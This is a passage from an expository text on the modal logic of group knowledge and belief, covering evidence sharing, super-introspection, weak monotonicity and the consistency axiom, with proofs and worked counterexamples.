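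So virtual group knowledge is the result of one particular procedure, full disclosure, and a group can sometimes come to know more by communicating differently. Calling it the group's "epistemic potential" can therefore be misleading. Alice and Bob still have a good reason to prefer full disclosure. Their evidence is the same in both worlds, but Charles is innocent at w3. The partial exchange would convince them of his guilt even there, while full disclosure would reveal the combination of evidence that could exonerate him. Since they cannot tell which world they are in, they cannot know that it is safe to leave something out.

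Group members could also share all their beliefs instead of their evidence, an option that Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes mention but do not develop. Alice and Bob would then find that they agree about the verdict, as they do under the cautious definition of group belief, and might well keep it. The argument that fallible agents cannot separate their knowledge from their other beliefs rules out sharing only knowledge, but does not settle whether they should share beliefs or evidence. Sharing evidence has the advantage of revealing conflicts between the members' reasons that their conclusions can hide.

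Finally, the update assumes perfect communication. As with resolution, members receive each other's evidence directly, even if no sentence could express it. They also trust each other completely, so Alice's hard evidence becomes hard evidence for Bob. If members distrust each other or have trouble explaining their evidence, they may come to know something quite different.

### Axioms for sharing

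To reason about sharing, we add an operator [share_I] to the language for each group I. The formula [share_I]φ is true at w in M if and only if φ is true at w in M(share_I). Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes axiomatise the operator with reduction axioms, which move it past one symbol at a time. We write J+I for the union of J and I if the two groups have a member in common, and for J alone otherwise.

| Symbol after [share_I] | Reduction axiom |
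|---|---|
| Atom | [share_I]p ↔ p |
| Negation | [share_I]¬φ ↔ ¬[share_I]φ |
| Soft evidence | [share_I]□_J φ ↔ □_{J+I}[share_I]φ |
| Hard evidence | [share_I][∀]_J φ ↔ [∀]_{J+I}[share_I]φ |

A law for conjunction follows from the one for negation and the usual closure principles. The atomic axiom holds because sharing changes only the agents' evidence, not the plain facts. The last two axioms depend on who has which evidence after the event. Suppose Alice and Bob share their evidence. Bob now has Alice's evidence too, so Bob and Carol together have the evidence of all three, although Alice is not in their group. If a group J has no member in common with the sharing group I, J's evidence does not change.

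Since the two evidence operators define belief and knowledge, repeated use of these axioms also yields:

- [share_I]B_J φ ↔ B_{J+I}[share_I]φ
- [share_I]K_J φ ↔ K_{J+I}[share_I]φ

A second dynamic logic has basic operators for the knowledge and belief of each individual and of the group A of all agents. Its only sharing operator is [share_A]. For any agent i, its axioms include [share_A]K_i φ ↔ K_A[share_A]φ, as well as the versions with B in place of K and with A in place of i. Sharing must be restricted to the whole group A because if a and b share evidence while c does not, what a knows afterwards depends on K_ab, which this language does not contain.

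These axioms reduce every formula to one without sharing operators. For example, we can work out when a will know, after everyone has shared, that b knows p:

1. [share_A]K_a K_b p is equivalent to K_A[share_A]K_b p.
2. This is equivalent to K_A K_A[share_A]p, and then to K_A K_A p.
3. By truth and positive introspection, it is equivalent to K_A p.

So a will know that b knows p exactly when p was virtual group knowledge before they shared. If a formula contains several sharing operators, we push an innermost one inwards until it reaches the atoms and disappears, then repeat with the next. The language with sharing is therefore no more expressive than the static language, although its formulas are often easier to read.

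The reduction also carries completeness from the static logics to the dynamic ones:

1. Let φ be a valid formula that may contain sharing operators. The reduction axioms prove φ ↔ φ′ for some φ′ without them.
2. The axioms are sound, so φ′ is valid too.
3. The static logic is complete, so it proves φ′.
4. From φ′ and φ ↔ φ′ we can derive φ.

Decidability carries over in the same way, because we can test φ by translating it into φ′ and running the decision procedure for the static logic. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes obtain completeness and decidability for both the dynamic logic of evidence with sharing in any group and the dynamic logic of knowledge and belief with sharing among all agents.

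### Knowing something that sharing makes false

By the theorem about sharing, K_i Q holds after sharing exactly when K_A Q holds before, where Q is a fixed set of worlds. For formulas, the law is that [share_A]K_i φ is equivalent to K_A[share_A]φ. The right-hand side cannot in general be replaced by K_A φ, because sharing can change the worlds at which φ is true if φ is about what agents know or believe.

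The formula "p, and b does not know p", used earlier to show that distributed knowledge can differ from what members know after a conversation, shows the same for this definition. Suppose there are two worlds, s where p is true and t where p is false. Agent a has hard evidence that settles whether p is true, and b has no evidence. Before they share their evidence, b knows p at neither world, so the formula is true at s and false at t. The pair's cell at s is {s}, so K_A(p ∧ ¬K_b p) is true at s. After they share, b has a's evidence and knows p at s, so the formula is false at both worlds and neither agent can know it.

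This holds in every model and for every agent i, because the axioms turn [share_A]K_i(p ∧ ¬K_b p) into K_A[share_A](p ∧ ¬K_b p) and then into K_A(p ∧ ¬K_A p), which is never true, as with resolution.

Because of such formulas, virtual group knowledge cannot always be described as what the members will know after sharing. The description is exact for formulas without knowledge, belief or evidence operators, since sharing does not change their truth value and [share_A]K_i φ ↔ K_A φ is a theorem. For other formulas, K_A φ means that after sharing, each member will know that φ was true before they shared.

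## Checking introspection: does the group know what its members believe?

When members share all their evidence, they learn about each other as well as about the world. If each member knows what she believes, we might therefore expect the group to know it too. Baltag and colleagues make this the first of three axioms that connect the group A of all agents with its members. They call it super-introspection, a name that dos Santos Gomes had suggested. It strengthens an individual law that Stalnaker's agents already obey:

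- Strong positive introspection: B_i φ → K_i B_i φ
- Super-introspection: B_i φ → K_A B_i φ

The two colleagues who left the alarm off show how much the second law adds. At u2, where nobody set the alarm, c believes that d set it and d believes that c set it. Since d's justification is {u3}, the world where c did set the alarm, d also believes that c remembers setting it, and so is wrong about what c believes. But at both u1 and u2, c believes that d set the alarm, and u2 is the only world the pair cannot rule out. The pair therefore knows that c believes this and that c is mistaken.

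*On Modal Logics of Group Belief* describes distributed belief as the belief of an external observer who knows all the members' beliefs. By super-introspection, the virtual group has the same knowledge as this observer. But the group need not adopt the beliefs it knows about, which is how it avoids inheriting their contradictions.

### Why the law holds

An agent's beliefs depend only on which of her hard-evidence cells the actual world is in. By definition, B_i Q is true at w if and only if Π_i(w) ⊆ Cl_i(Int_i(Q)), and w occurs on the right-hand side only inside Π_i(w). The proof follows from this:

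1. Suppose B_i Q is true at w. Every world in Π_i(w) has the same cell as w, so B_i Q is true throughout Π_i(w).
2. The group's cell Π_A(w) is the intersection of the members' cells, so it lies inside Π_i(w). Hence B_i Q is true throughout Π_A(w).
3. Π_A(w) is open in the group's topology, contains w and is locally dense at w, since the closure of any set contains the set itself. It is therefore a true justification for B_i Q, and K_A B_i Q is true at w.

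The justification in step 3 is the group's hard evidence, so the group knows its members' beliefs with certainty, and no soft evidence can defeat this knowledge. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that each member has hard evidence about her own beliefs and that sharing turns this into hard evidence for everyone. The law is much less plausible when people misreport what they think or doubt each other's reports, as they may in a real conversation.

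The law is about beliefs that members hold before they share their evidence. At w2 in the murder trial, the pair knows that Alice believes Charles is guilty, but after they share their evidence, Bob knows only that she used to believe it.

### Why it has to be an axiom

Distributed knowledge obeys the corresponding law, B_i φ → D_A B_i φ, without any special axiom, because it follows from individual introspection and group monotonicity. For K_A, monotonicity fails, so we cannot go from K_i B_i φ to K_A B_i φ in the same way. The old argument does still work for hard evidence, which is monotone:

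1. Assume B_i φ, which abbreviates [∀]_i ◇_i □_i φ.
2. Hard evidence is positively introspective, so [∀]_i B_i φ.
3. Hard evidence is monotone, so [∀]_A B_i φ.
4. Whatever the group's hard evidence entails, the group knows. Hence K_A B_i φ.

In a language with evidence operators, super-introspection is therefore a theorem. The language of knowledge and belief has no operator for hard evidence, so steps 2 and 3 are unavailable and the logic must include super-introspection as an axiom. The axiom plays a similar role later in the completeness proof, where it ensures that the group's cells fit inside those of its members.

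The second group axiom, weak monotonicity, recovers part of the old argument. It is the law (K_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ, by which a member's knowledge becomes the group's if the group also believes it. Given this axiom, super-introspection is equivalent to a law that looks weaker:

B_i φ → B_A B_i φ

Super-introspection implies this law because the group believes whatever it knows. For the converse:

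1. Assume B_i φ. Strong positive introspection gives K_i B_i φ.
2. The law gives B_A B_i φ.
3. Weak monotonicity, with B_i φ in place of φ, gives K_A B_i φ.

So it would be enough to require the group to have the right beliefs about its members' beliefs. Member i's own introspection then turns those beliefs into knowledge.

### Doubts and disagreements

The group also knows what its members do not believe:

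¬B_i φ → K_A ¬B_i φ

Dos Santos Gomes proves this negative form directly from the models, by the same argument about cells. Baltag and colleagues leave it out of their axioms, and we can derive it from the positive form. The derivation first shows that nobody wrongly believes that she lacks a belief:

1. Assume B_i φ. Strong positive introspection gives K_i B_i φ.
2. Knowledge implies belief, so B_i B_i φ.
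3. Consistency of beliefs gives ¬B_i ¬B_i φ.
4. So B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬B_i φ is a theorem, and by contraposition so is B_i ¬B_i φ → ¬B_i φ.

The rest uses super-introspection:

5. Assume ¬B_i φ. Strong negative introspection gives K_i ¬B_i φ.
6. Knowledge implies belief, so B_i ¬B_i φ.
7. Super-introspection, with ¬B_i φ in place of φ, gives K_A B_i ¬B_i φ.
8. The group knows all consequences of what it knows, so the theorem in step 4 gives K_A ¬B_i φ.

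The derivation replaces the absence of a belief with a belief in that absence. A similar derivation leads from the negative form back to the positive one, so either could serve as the axiom.

Suppose one of the group's knowledge arrows leads from s to t. The positive form requires i's belief arrows from s to reach every world they reach from t, and the negative form requires the reverse. Together they mean that i has exactly the same beliefs at s and t, so the group can distinguish any two worlds where a member's beliefs differ.

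Consequently, the group is also never wrong about its members' beliefs. Suppose B_A B_i φ is true but B_i φ is false. The negative form gives K_A ¬B_i φ, and so B_A ¬B_i φ, which contradicts the consistency of the group's beliefs. The formulas B_i φ, B_A B_i φ and K_A B_i φ are therefore equivalent.

The group also knows when its members disagree. If a believes φ and b believes ¬φ, then by super-introspection the group knows that they hold these conflicting beliefs. In the coin toss where both guess, for example, the pair suspends judgement about the coin but knows that the guesses conflict.

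### Why the law fails for knowledge

The corresponding principle for knowledge, K_i φ → K_A K_i φ, is not valid. In the murder trial, K_a(P) = {w2, w4}, so Alice knows at w2 that Charles is guilty. The pair's only dense set is X, so the pair has no justification for K_a(P) and does not know at any world that Alice knows P.

The pair does know that Alice believes she knows that Charles is guilty. Since she believes he is guilty, full belief implies that she believes she knows it, and super-introspection then gives K_A B_a K_a P. Whether she really knows depends on whether her justification is true, in this case whether Charles intended to kill Daisy. Her evidence for this is the colleague's testimony, which the love letters contradict. The pair therefore has hard evidence about what Alice believes, but only soft, conflicting evidence about the facts that would make her belief knowledge.

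The negative version, ¬K_i φ → K_A ¬K_i φ, fails in the same model. Alice does not know that Charles is guilty at w1 and w3, but {w1, w3}, like {w2, w4}, is not dense.

No notion of group knowledge could satisfy K_i φ → K_A K_i φ without also satisfying K_i φ → K_A φ, the monotonicity law for single members:

1. Assume K_i φ. The law gives K_A K_i φ.
2. The group knows that K_i φ implies φ, so K_A φ.

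Conversely, monotonicity and the positive introspection of K_i imply super-introspection for knowledge, as in the classical derivation. Monotonicity and super-introspection for knowledge are therefore equivalent, so giving up the first means giving up the second. Topological distributed knowledge, the rival notion, keeps both. On this notion, Alice and Bob have distributed knowledge at w2 that Alice knows Charles is guilty.

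Even when a group knows φ, it may not know that a member knows φ. Suppose a car has a flat battery (y1), an empty tank (y2) or nothing wrong with it (y3), and starts only at y3. The battery is in fact flat. Agent a has noticed dim headlights, which is evidence for {y1}. Agent b has a faulty fuel gauge that reads empty, which is evidence for {y2}, and a neighbour's report that the engine failed, which is evidence for {y1, y2}. Neither agent can rule out any world with certainty.

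| | Justification that is true at y1 | Is it a justification for the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| The car won't start | {y1, y2} | yes |
| a knows that the car won't start | {y1} | no, because it contradicts {y2} |

Both agents know that the car won't start, and so does the pair. But agent a's knowledge is based only on the headlights, and the pair's evidence includes the gauge, which points to a different fault. So the pair does not know that a knows the car won't start.

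### Members may not know what the group believes

According to *On Modal Logics of Group Belief*, whether every member is aware of what the group believes is a crucial issue for any theory of group belief. For virtual group belief, the corresponding law would be B_A φ → K_i B_A φ. The earlier two-world model, where p is true at s and false at t and only a has evidence about p, refutes this law.

| | Cells | Open sets |
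|---|---|---|
| a | {s} and {t} | ∅, {s}, {t}, {s, t} |
| b | {s, t} | ∅, {s, t} |
| a and b together | {s} and {t} | ∅, {s}, {t}, {s, t} |

At s the pair believes p, and at t it believes ¬p, so B_A p is true only at s. The only non-empty open set for b is {s, t}, which is not contained in {s}. So at s, b neither knows nor believes that the pair believes p. At t, the pair does not believe p, and b does not know this either.

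Members can also hold false beliefs about what the group believes. When c leaves without setting the alarm, c's justification is {u1}, the world where d set it. At u1 the pair would believe that d set the alarm, so c believes that the pair believes this. But the actual world is u2, where the pair believes that nobody set it.

We should expect this of a virtual attitude, since if b always knew what the group believed, b would already know the result of a conversation that has not taken place. The group does know what each member believes (super-introspection) because it has all of each member's evidence, whereas a member usually has only part of the group's.

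### The axiom does not follow from the others

To show that super-introspection does not follow from the other axioms, we need a model where they all hold and it fails. Super-introspection is valid in every topological evidence model, so we use a pseudo-model, where the group's arrows do not have to come from those of its members.

Take two worlds, s and t, with p true only at s. Each member's arrows, for both knowledge and belief, lead from each world only to itself. The group's arrows, again for both, lead from each world to both worlds. It follows that:

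- K_i φ and B_i φ are true at a world exactly when φ is true there.
- K_A φ and B_A φ are true exactly when φ is true at both worlds.

The other axioms all hold, whichever atoms are true at s and t:

- Stalnaker's axioms for a member reduce to φ → φ or φ → ¬¬φ.
- Stalnaker's axioms for the group hold because its relation is an equivalence relation and its knowledge and belief coincide.
- Weak monotonicity holds because anything the group believes, it already knows.
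- The third group axiom, consistency of group belief with distributed knowledge, forbids the group to believe that the members' pieces of knowledge are not all true. Anything a member knows at a world is true there, and the group considers that world possible, so it never believes this.

The rules of inference preserve truth at both worlds, so every formula derivable from these axioms is true at s and at t. But B_i p is true at s and false at t, which makes K_A B_i p false at s. Super-introspection therefore fails at s, so it is not derivable.

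In this model the members know every truth, and the group knows only what is true at both worlds. Weak monotonicity and the consistency axiom allow this because weak monotonicity applies only to what the group already believes, and consistency only rules beliefs out. A group that believes as little as possible satisfies both. Super-introspection is the only one of the three group axioms that gives the group knowledge without first requiring it to believe something.

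## Checking monotonicity: when does a member's knowledge become the group's?

By super-introspection, a group knows what its members believe, but it may still lack what they know. In the murder trial Alice knows that Charles is guilty, and the pair does not. Weak monotonicity gives a condition under which a member's knowledge does carry over to the group:

(K_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ

The proof takes two lines:

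1. Assume K_i φ and B_A φ. Since i knows φ, she has true evidence for it, and the group's evidence includes hers. Hence □_A φ.
2. Group knowledge is true evidence plus group belief, K_A φ ↔ □_A φ ∧ B_A φ. Hence K_A φ.

Line 2 uses the same fact as the single-agent case, that the union of a true piece of evidence and a justification is a true justification. Here the member supplies the true evidence, which other members' evidence may contradict, and the group supplies the justification, which may be false.

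Line 1 uses only the member's true evidence, so (□_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ is also valid, and i need not know φ. For example, in the case of the missing painting, agent b did not know that Xavier was innocent, because b's two witnesses contradicted each other. Once a's evidence led the pair to believe it, b's true evidence against Wendy was enough to make that belief knowledge.

Read in the other direction, the law describes how a member's knowledge gets lost:

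(K_i φ ∧ ¬K_A φ) → ¬B_A φ

If a member knows φ but the group does not, the group does not believe φ either.

### The trial without the letters

To see knowledge carry over, suppose that Charles never forged the love letters. Alice's evidence stays as it was, and Bob has only the drunk witness, {w1, w2}. The smallest open set of the pair around each world is then:

| World | Smallest open set that contains it |
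|---|---|
| w1 (he killed her without intent) | {w1, w2} |
| w2 (he killed her and meant to) | {w2} |
| w3 (he did neither) | {w3, w4} |
| w4 (he only meant to) | {w4} |

Every non-empty open set contains w2 or w4, so any set that contains both is dense. The proposition P that Charles is guilty is the set {w1, w2, w4}, which is open and contains both. The pair therefore believes P at every world and knows it wherever it is true, including the actual world w2. Ed's alibi is still among the evidence, but without the letters nothing separates w3, where Charles is innocent, from w4, where he is guilty.

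Not all of the members' knowledge at w2 survives:

| Proposition | Who knows it at w2 | Does the pair believe it? | Does the pair know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles is guilty | Alice and Bob | yes | yes |
| He intended to kill Daisy | Alice | yes | yes |
| He killed Daisy | Bob | no, because Ed's alibi contradicts it | no |

At w1 the pair needs both halves of the proof. The colleague's testimony, {w2, w4}, is a justification, so the pair believes that Charles is guilty, but that testimony is false at w1. Bob's witness is right at w1, but Ed contradicts him. Neither piece of evidence is a true justification, but their union, P, is.

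### When the group will believe it

Weak monotonicity does not settle when the group believes φ. Dos Santos Gomes proves a sufficient condition: the group believes φ if, for some member i, it has no evidence that i does not know φ. Alice knows P at w2 and w4, so evidence that she does not know it would have to lie inside {w1, w3}. The letters support exactly that set. Without them, no non-empty open set lies inside {w1, w3}, so the pair believes P.

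The condition need not hold for every member. Bob knows P only at w1 and w2, and Ed's alibi, {w3, w4}, is evidence that Bob does not know P, but the pair still believes P.

For a group, having no evidence against i's knowledge amounts to believing that i knows φ, because the worlds where i knows φ form an open set. When such a belief is true, the group also knows that i knows:

1. Assume K_i φ and B_A K_i φ.
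2. Positive introspection for i gives K_i K_i φ.
3. Weak monotonicity, with K_i φ in place of φ, gives K_A K_i φ.

We saw that K_i φ → K_A K_i φ is invalid, and this derivation shows that only the group's belief is missing.

The law also covers knowledge that the members have only between them. Suppose a knows φ, b knows ψ, the two together entail χ, and the group believes χ. It may not believe φ or ψ, so we cannot apply the law to them directly, but we can apply it to weaker propositions:

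1. Since a knows φ, she knows φ ∨ χ. Since the group believes χ, it believes φ ∨ χ. By weak monotonicity, K_A(φ ∨ χ).
2. The same steps for b give K_A(ψ ∨ χ).
3. From these the group can infer (φ ∧ ψ) ∨ χ. Since φ ∧ ψ entails χ, K_A χ.

The argument works for any number of members, so whenever a group believes something that is topological distributed knowledge, it also has virtual knowledge of it. In the original trial, guilt was distributed knowledge at w2 but not virtual knowledge, which was possible only because the pair did not believe it.

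### Nearby laws that fail

Could the member's contribution be weaker than knowledge? Suppose we ask only that she believe φ:

(B_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ

This fails when φ is false. In the trial without the letters, Alice, Bob and the pair all believe at w3 that Charles is guilty, but he is innocent.

Adding that φ is true does not rescue the law:

(φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ

We can turn a three-world, single-agent model from Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues into a counterexample. Suppose Tom and Mia share a house, and at most one of them is in. Agent a, at the door, hears what sounds like Mia's voice, which is evidence that she is in, {x1}. Tom's bicycle is gone, which is evidence that he is out, {x1, x2}. In fact the voice is a recording, someone has stolen the bicycle, and Tom is in.

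| World | Who is in | "Somebody is in" |
|---|---|---|
| x0 (actual) | Tom | true |
| x1 | Mia | true |
| x2 | nobody | false |

Agent b has no evidence, so the pair has the same evidence as a. Every non-empty open set contains x1, so {x1} is a justification, and both a and the pair believe that somebody is in. Their belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because the only open set that contains x0 is the trivial one, so they have no true evidence for it.

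We might instead keep the member's knowledge and weaken the condition on the group, asking only that it not believe the opposite:

(K_i φ ∧ ¬B_A ¬φ) → K_A φ

The original trial is a counterexample to this at w2. Alice knows that Charles is guilty, and the pair does not believe that he is innocent. But the pair has no opinion on his guilt, so it does not know that he is guilty. For a member's knowledge to become the group's, the group must also believe what the member knows.

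### Defeat by misleading evidence

Epistemologists have long discussed how a single person can lose knowledge in this way. After Gettier's counterexamples, Michael Clark proposed in 1963 that knowledge needs a justification that uses no falsehood. Keith Lehrer, Thomas Paxson and Peter Klein proposed a stronger condition, that no further truth the person might learn should defeat the justification. Loretta's tax return is a problem for that condition, because learning a truth makes her lose what she seems to know.

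Klein responded by discounting misleading defeaters, which defeat a justification by supporting a falsehood. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues make this precise by calling a proposition misleading at a world if adding it to the agent's evidence produces some new piece of evidence that is false there. The accountant's letter is misleading because, together with Loretta's trust in him, it yields new, false evidence that she does not owe $500. They prove that an agent knows P exactly when she has a justification for P that no nonmisleading proposition can defeat.

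Agent a at the door would go on believing that somebody is in whatever nonmisleading evidence she received, but her belief is not knowledge, because no single justification for it would survive every such addition. If she got evidence that Tom is in, the supposed voice of Mia would no longer be a justification, and her belief would rest on "Tom or Mia is in" instead.

In a group, the possible defeaters of a member's knowledge come from the other members' evidence. We saw that her knowledge carries over to the group if everyone's evidence is true. It is enough that every piece of evidence she gains is true, even if some of her own is false, because each new piece then overlaps her true justification. If the group does not know something she knows, at least one piece she gained must have been misleading.

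For Alice at w2, adding the drunk witness produces {w1, w2} and {w2}. Both are true, so she still knows that Charles is guilty. Adding the letters produces false evidence, and she no longer knows that he is guilty. Misleading evidence does not always defeat knowledge of Charles's guilt, though. In the trial without the letters, Ed's alibi is misleading for Bob and defeats his knowledge that Charles killed Daisy, but his knowledge that Charles is guilty carries over to the pair.

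Weak monotonicity implies that such defeat always removes the belief along with the knowledge, which is open to doubt. At w1, Charles killed Daisy without meaning to. The pair has no opinion on whether he killed her, because Bob's witness and Ed contradict each other, but it thinks him guilty because it falsely believes that he intended to kill her. Many people would call its belief in his guilt a lucky true belief. By the definition, however, it is knowledge, since "he killed her or meant to" is a true justification.

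The doubt grows if the pair then learns the truth that Charles had no intent, {w1, w3}. Combined with Ed's alibi, this leaves only {w3}, so the pair stops believing that he is guilty. A strict defeasibility theorist would conclude that the pair never knew, since learning a truth defeated its belief. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues can reply that this truth is misleading, because it defeats the belief only in combination with Ed's lie. But the strict theory also denies that Loretta knows what she owes, so the pair's case alone is a poor reason to adopt it.

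Someone who wants to grant knowledge to Loretta and deny it to the pair could argue that nothing in Loretta's evidence contradicts her calculation before the letter arrives, whereas Ed already contradicts the pair's only true evidence of guilt. Denying the pair knowledge on this basis would mean no longer counting the union of a contested truth and an uncontested falsehood as a justification. The proof of weak monotonicity depends on such unions, so the law holds if and only if they count as justifications.

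### The axiom is not redundant

Weak monotonicity does not follow from the other axioms. As with super-introspection, a pseudo-model shows this. It has three worlds, s, t and u, and p is false only at t.

| From | Each member's knowledge arrows lead to | The group's knowledge arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| s | s, u | s, t, u |
| t | t, u | t, u |
| u | u | u |

All belief arrows, for the members and for the group, lead to u, so at any world everyone believes φ exactly when φ is true at u.

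At s each member knows p, since p is true at s and u. The group believes p, since p is true at u. But the group does not know p, because one of its knowledge arrows leads to t. Weak monotonicity therefore fails at s. The other axioms hold for every formula:

- Stalnaker's axioms hold for the members and the group. Each knowledge relation is reflexive and transitive, and u is the one final world that all arrows eventually reach.
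- Super-introspection holds because a member's beliefs are the same at all three worlds, so the group cannot be in doubt about them.
- Consistency of group belief with distributed knowledge holds because every member has a knowledge arrow to u from every world. If each member i knows some φ_i, all the φ_i are true at u, so the group does not believe that their conjunction is false.

So weak monotonicity is not derivable from them.

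In the model, the group considers t possible although every member has ruled it out and the group itself believes t is not the actual world. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes exclude this by requiring that, in a pseudo-model, whenever a group's knowledge arrow leads from one world to another, either the group's belief arrow or every member's knowledge arrow does too. The group's knowledge arrow from s to t satisfies neither alternative.

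## Checking consistency: can the group believe against what its members know?

By weak monotonicity, a group that lacks a member's knowledge of φ does not believe φ either. This leaves open whether the group might believe the opposite, so that Alice and Bob, who both know that Charles is guilty, could pool their evidence and become convinced that he is innocent. The third group axiom excludes this. If the agents are 1, …, n, it reads:

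(K_1 φ_1 ∧ … ∧ K_n φ_n) → ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n)

If each member i knows φ_i, the group does not believe that at least one φ_i is false. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes call this axiom consistency of group belief with distributed knowledge, or CBD.

### One proposition from each member

The formulas φ_1, …, φ_n can be any formulas, so each member can contribute something different. A member with nothing to contribute can supply a tautology, which everyone knows. If all members but i do this, the axiom reduces to a simpler law:

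K_i φ → ¬B_A ¬φ

The full axiom also covers what the members know only by combining their knowledge. At w2 in the murder trial, Alice knows that Charles intended to kill Daisy and Bob knows that he killed her, but neither knows both. By CBD, the pair does not believe that at least one of these claims is false. This also follows directly from the pair's evidence, {w2}, which contradicts that proposition, {w1, w3, w4}.

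In a language with an operator for topological distributed knowledge, the axiom has a shorter form:

D_A φ → ¬B_A ¬φ

The language of the axioms has no such operator, so the conjunctions do its work. To derive CBD from the short form:

1. Suppose each member i knows φ_i. Whatever a member knows is distributed knowledge, so D_A φ_i for each i.
2. Distributed knowledge is closed under conjunction, so D_A(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n).
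3. The short form gives ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n).

For the converse, recall that on the definition by Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González, D_A φ is true exactly when each member i knows some proposition Q_i and these propositions together entail φ:

1. CBD, applied to the Q_i, implies that the group does not believe that they are not all true.
2. If the group believed ¬φ, it would also believe this weaker proposition. So it does not believe ¬φ.

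Step 1 treats propositions as sets of worlds, and a given model may have no formula that defines Q_i. But we can always change the valuation so that some atom is true exactly on Q_i. If CBD holds under every valuation, then so does the short form.

### Why the law holds

The proof needs only one fact about each member's knowledge, which is that it rests on true evidence.

1. Suppose each member i knows φ_i at w. Then i has an open set U_i that contains w and lies inside φ_i.
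2. The intersection U of these sets is open in the group's topology. It contains w, and every φ_i is true throughout it.
3. Suppose the group also believed that the φ_i are not all true. It would then have a justification V on which at least one φ_i is false at every world.
4. The closure of V contains the group's cell at w, and therefore w itself. So every open set around w overlaps V, including U.
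5. At a world in both U and V, the φ_i would all be true and not all be true, which is impossible.

Since the proof never uses the members' own justifications, the law also holds with □_i in place of K_i. In the missing painting case, for example, agent b does not know that Wendy is the thief, but b has true evidence that she is, so the pair cannot believe that she is innocent.

In the language with evidence operators, this stronger law is a theorem:

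1. B_A ¬φ abbreviates [∀]_A ◇_A □_A ¬φ. Hard evidence is true, so this implies ◇_A □_A ¬φ.
2. True evidence for ¬φ implies ¬φ, so ◇_A ¬φ, which is equivalent to ¬□_A φ.
3. By contraposition, □_A φ → ¬B_A ¬φ.
4. If each member has true evidence for φ_i, monotonicity of evidence gives the group true evidence for their conjunction, and step 3 applies.

The language of knowledge and belief cannot express these steps, so CBD has to be an axiom there, as super-introspection does.

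CBD also ensures that the group could add its members' knowledge to its own beliefs without giving any up. If the "wise man" of Halpern and Moses, who knows what each member knows, told the group that the actual world lies in U, the group's new cell would be the part of its old one inside U. Every non-empty open set inside the new cell was already an open set inside the old one, so it overlaps each of the group's justifications. Those justifications therefore still hold. The pair in the murder trial would keep the little it believes and learn that Charles is guilty.

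### Why belief is not enough

If we replace knowledge with belief in the premise, the law becomes:

(B_1 φ_1 ∧ … ∧ B_n φ_n) → ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n)

The simplest counterexample is the two-world model that Ramírez Abarca used to object to non-monotonic group knowledge. In this model, p is true only at s, a has the evidence {s}, and b has the evidence {t}. As before, belief requires the closure of a proposition's interior to cover the cell, which is {s, t} for everyone.

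| | Closure of the interior of p | Closure of the interior of ¬p | Believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {s, t} | ∅ | p |
| b | ∅ | {s, t} | ¬p |
| a and b together | {s} | {t} | neither |

Let φ_a be p and φ_b be ¬p. The premise is true at both worlds. The pair believes ¬(p ∧ ¬p), which is a tautology, so the conclusion is false. Yet the pair's beliefs are consistent, because the pair believes only what is true at both worlds. Distributed belief, which pools the two beliefs themselves, would be contradictory here.

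CBD explains why the pair must suspend judgement. At s, a's evidence is true, so a knows p and the pair cannot believe ¬p. At t, b knows ¬p, so the pair cannot believe p. The pair cannot tell s from t, so it has the same beliefs at both and can believe neither p nor ¬p at either.

The law for belief fails even if all the members share the belief. Both colleagues who left the alarm off falsely believed that it was on, and together they know that it is off. The law can also fail when the shared belief is true. Suppose that in a fourth world, u4, a caretaker came by later and set the alarm. Neither colleague can rule this out, but each believes that the other set the alarm and, if the other did not, that nobody did.

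| Agent | Cell at u4 | Soft evidence in that cell | Believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | {u1, u2, u4} | {u1}, {u1, u2} | d set the alarm |
| d | {u2, u3, u4} | {u3}, {u2, u3} | c set the alarm |
| c and d together | {u2, u4} | {u2} | nobody set the alarm |

Their cells rule out u1 and u3, so only {u2} remains of their fallback evidence, and the alarm is off there. This set overlaps every non-empty open set in the pair's cell, so the pair believes that the alarm is off. But it is on, as each colleague believed individually. CBD does not protect their belief because neither of them has true evidence for it. Each was right by luck, because of mistakes that pooling their evidence removes.

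### The group knows it or suspends judgement

Together, weak monotonicity and CBD determine what happens when a member's knowledge fails to carry over:

1. Assume K_i φ and ¬K_A φ.
2. Weak monotonicity gives ¬B_A φ, since a group that believed φ would know it.
3. CBD, with a tautology for every other member, gives ¬B_A ¬φ.

If a member knows φ, the group either knows φ too or believes neither φ nor ¬φ: (K_i φ ∧ ¬K_A φ) → (¬B_A φ ∧ ¬B_A ¬φ). The same is true if φ is only distributed knowledge, because a group that believes something its members distributedly know also knows it.

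The murder trial and two related examples illustrate the second possibility. In each, the group has one piece of evidence that contradicts φ and another that contradicts ¬φ, so it believes neither.

| Case | φ | Who knows φ | Evidence against φ | Evidence against ¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial, at w2 | Charles is guilty | Alice and Bob | {w3} | {w2} |
| The trial without the letters, at w2 | Charles killed Daisy | Bob | {w4} | {w2} |
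| Loretta and her husband, at x1 | Loretta owes $500 | Loretta | {x3} | {x1} |

There is always evidence of the second kind, because the group keeps the true evidence on which the member's knowledge rests.

This limits the damage misleading evidence can do, though the group can still hold false beliefs. In the trial without the letters, the pair falsely believes at w1 that Charles intended to kill Daisy. CBD allows this because neither Alice nor Bob has true evidence at w1 that he did not intend to.

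The limit also depends on giving all evidence equal standing. If a has the evidence {s} and nine other members each have the evidence {t}, the group's topology is the same as if only one of the nine had {t}, so the group suspends judgement. a's evidence prevents the group from believing a falsehood if the actual world is s, but it also prevents the nine from passing on what they know if the actual world is t. In real groups, the majority might well persuade a to give up a true belief. A model that weighed the evidence could represent this, but the group might then believe ¬p while a knows p, and CBD would fail.

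Like the other two group axioms, CBD would follow from monotonicity, K_i φ → K_A φ, if that law were valid:

1. Suppose each member i knows φ_i. Monotonicity gives K_A φ_i for each i, and so K_A(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n).
2. The group believes what it knows, so B_A(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n).
3. The group's beliefs are consistent, so ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n).

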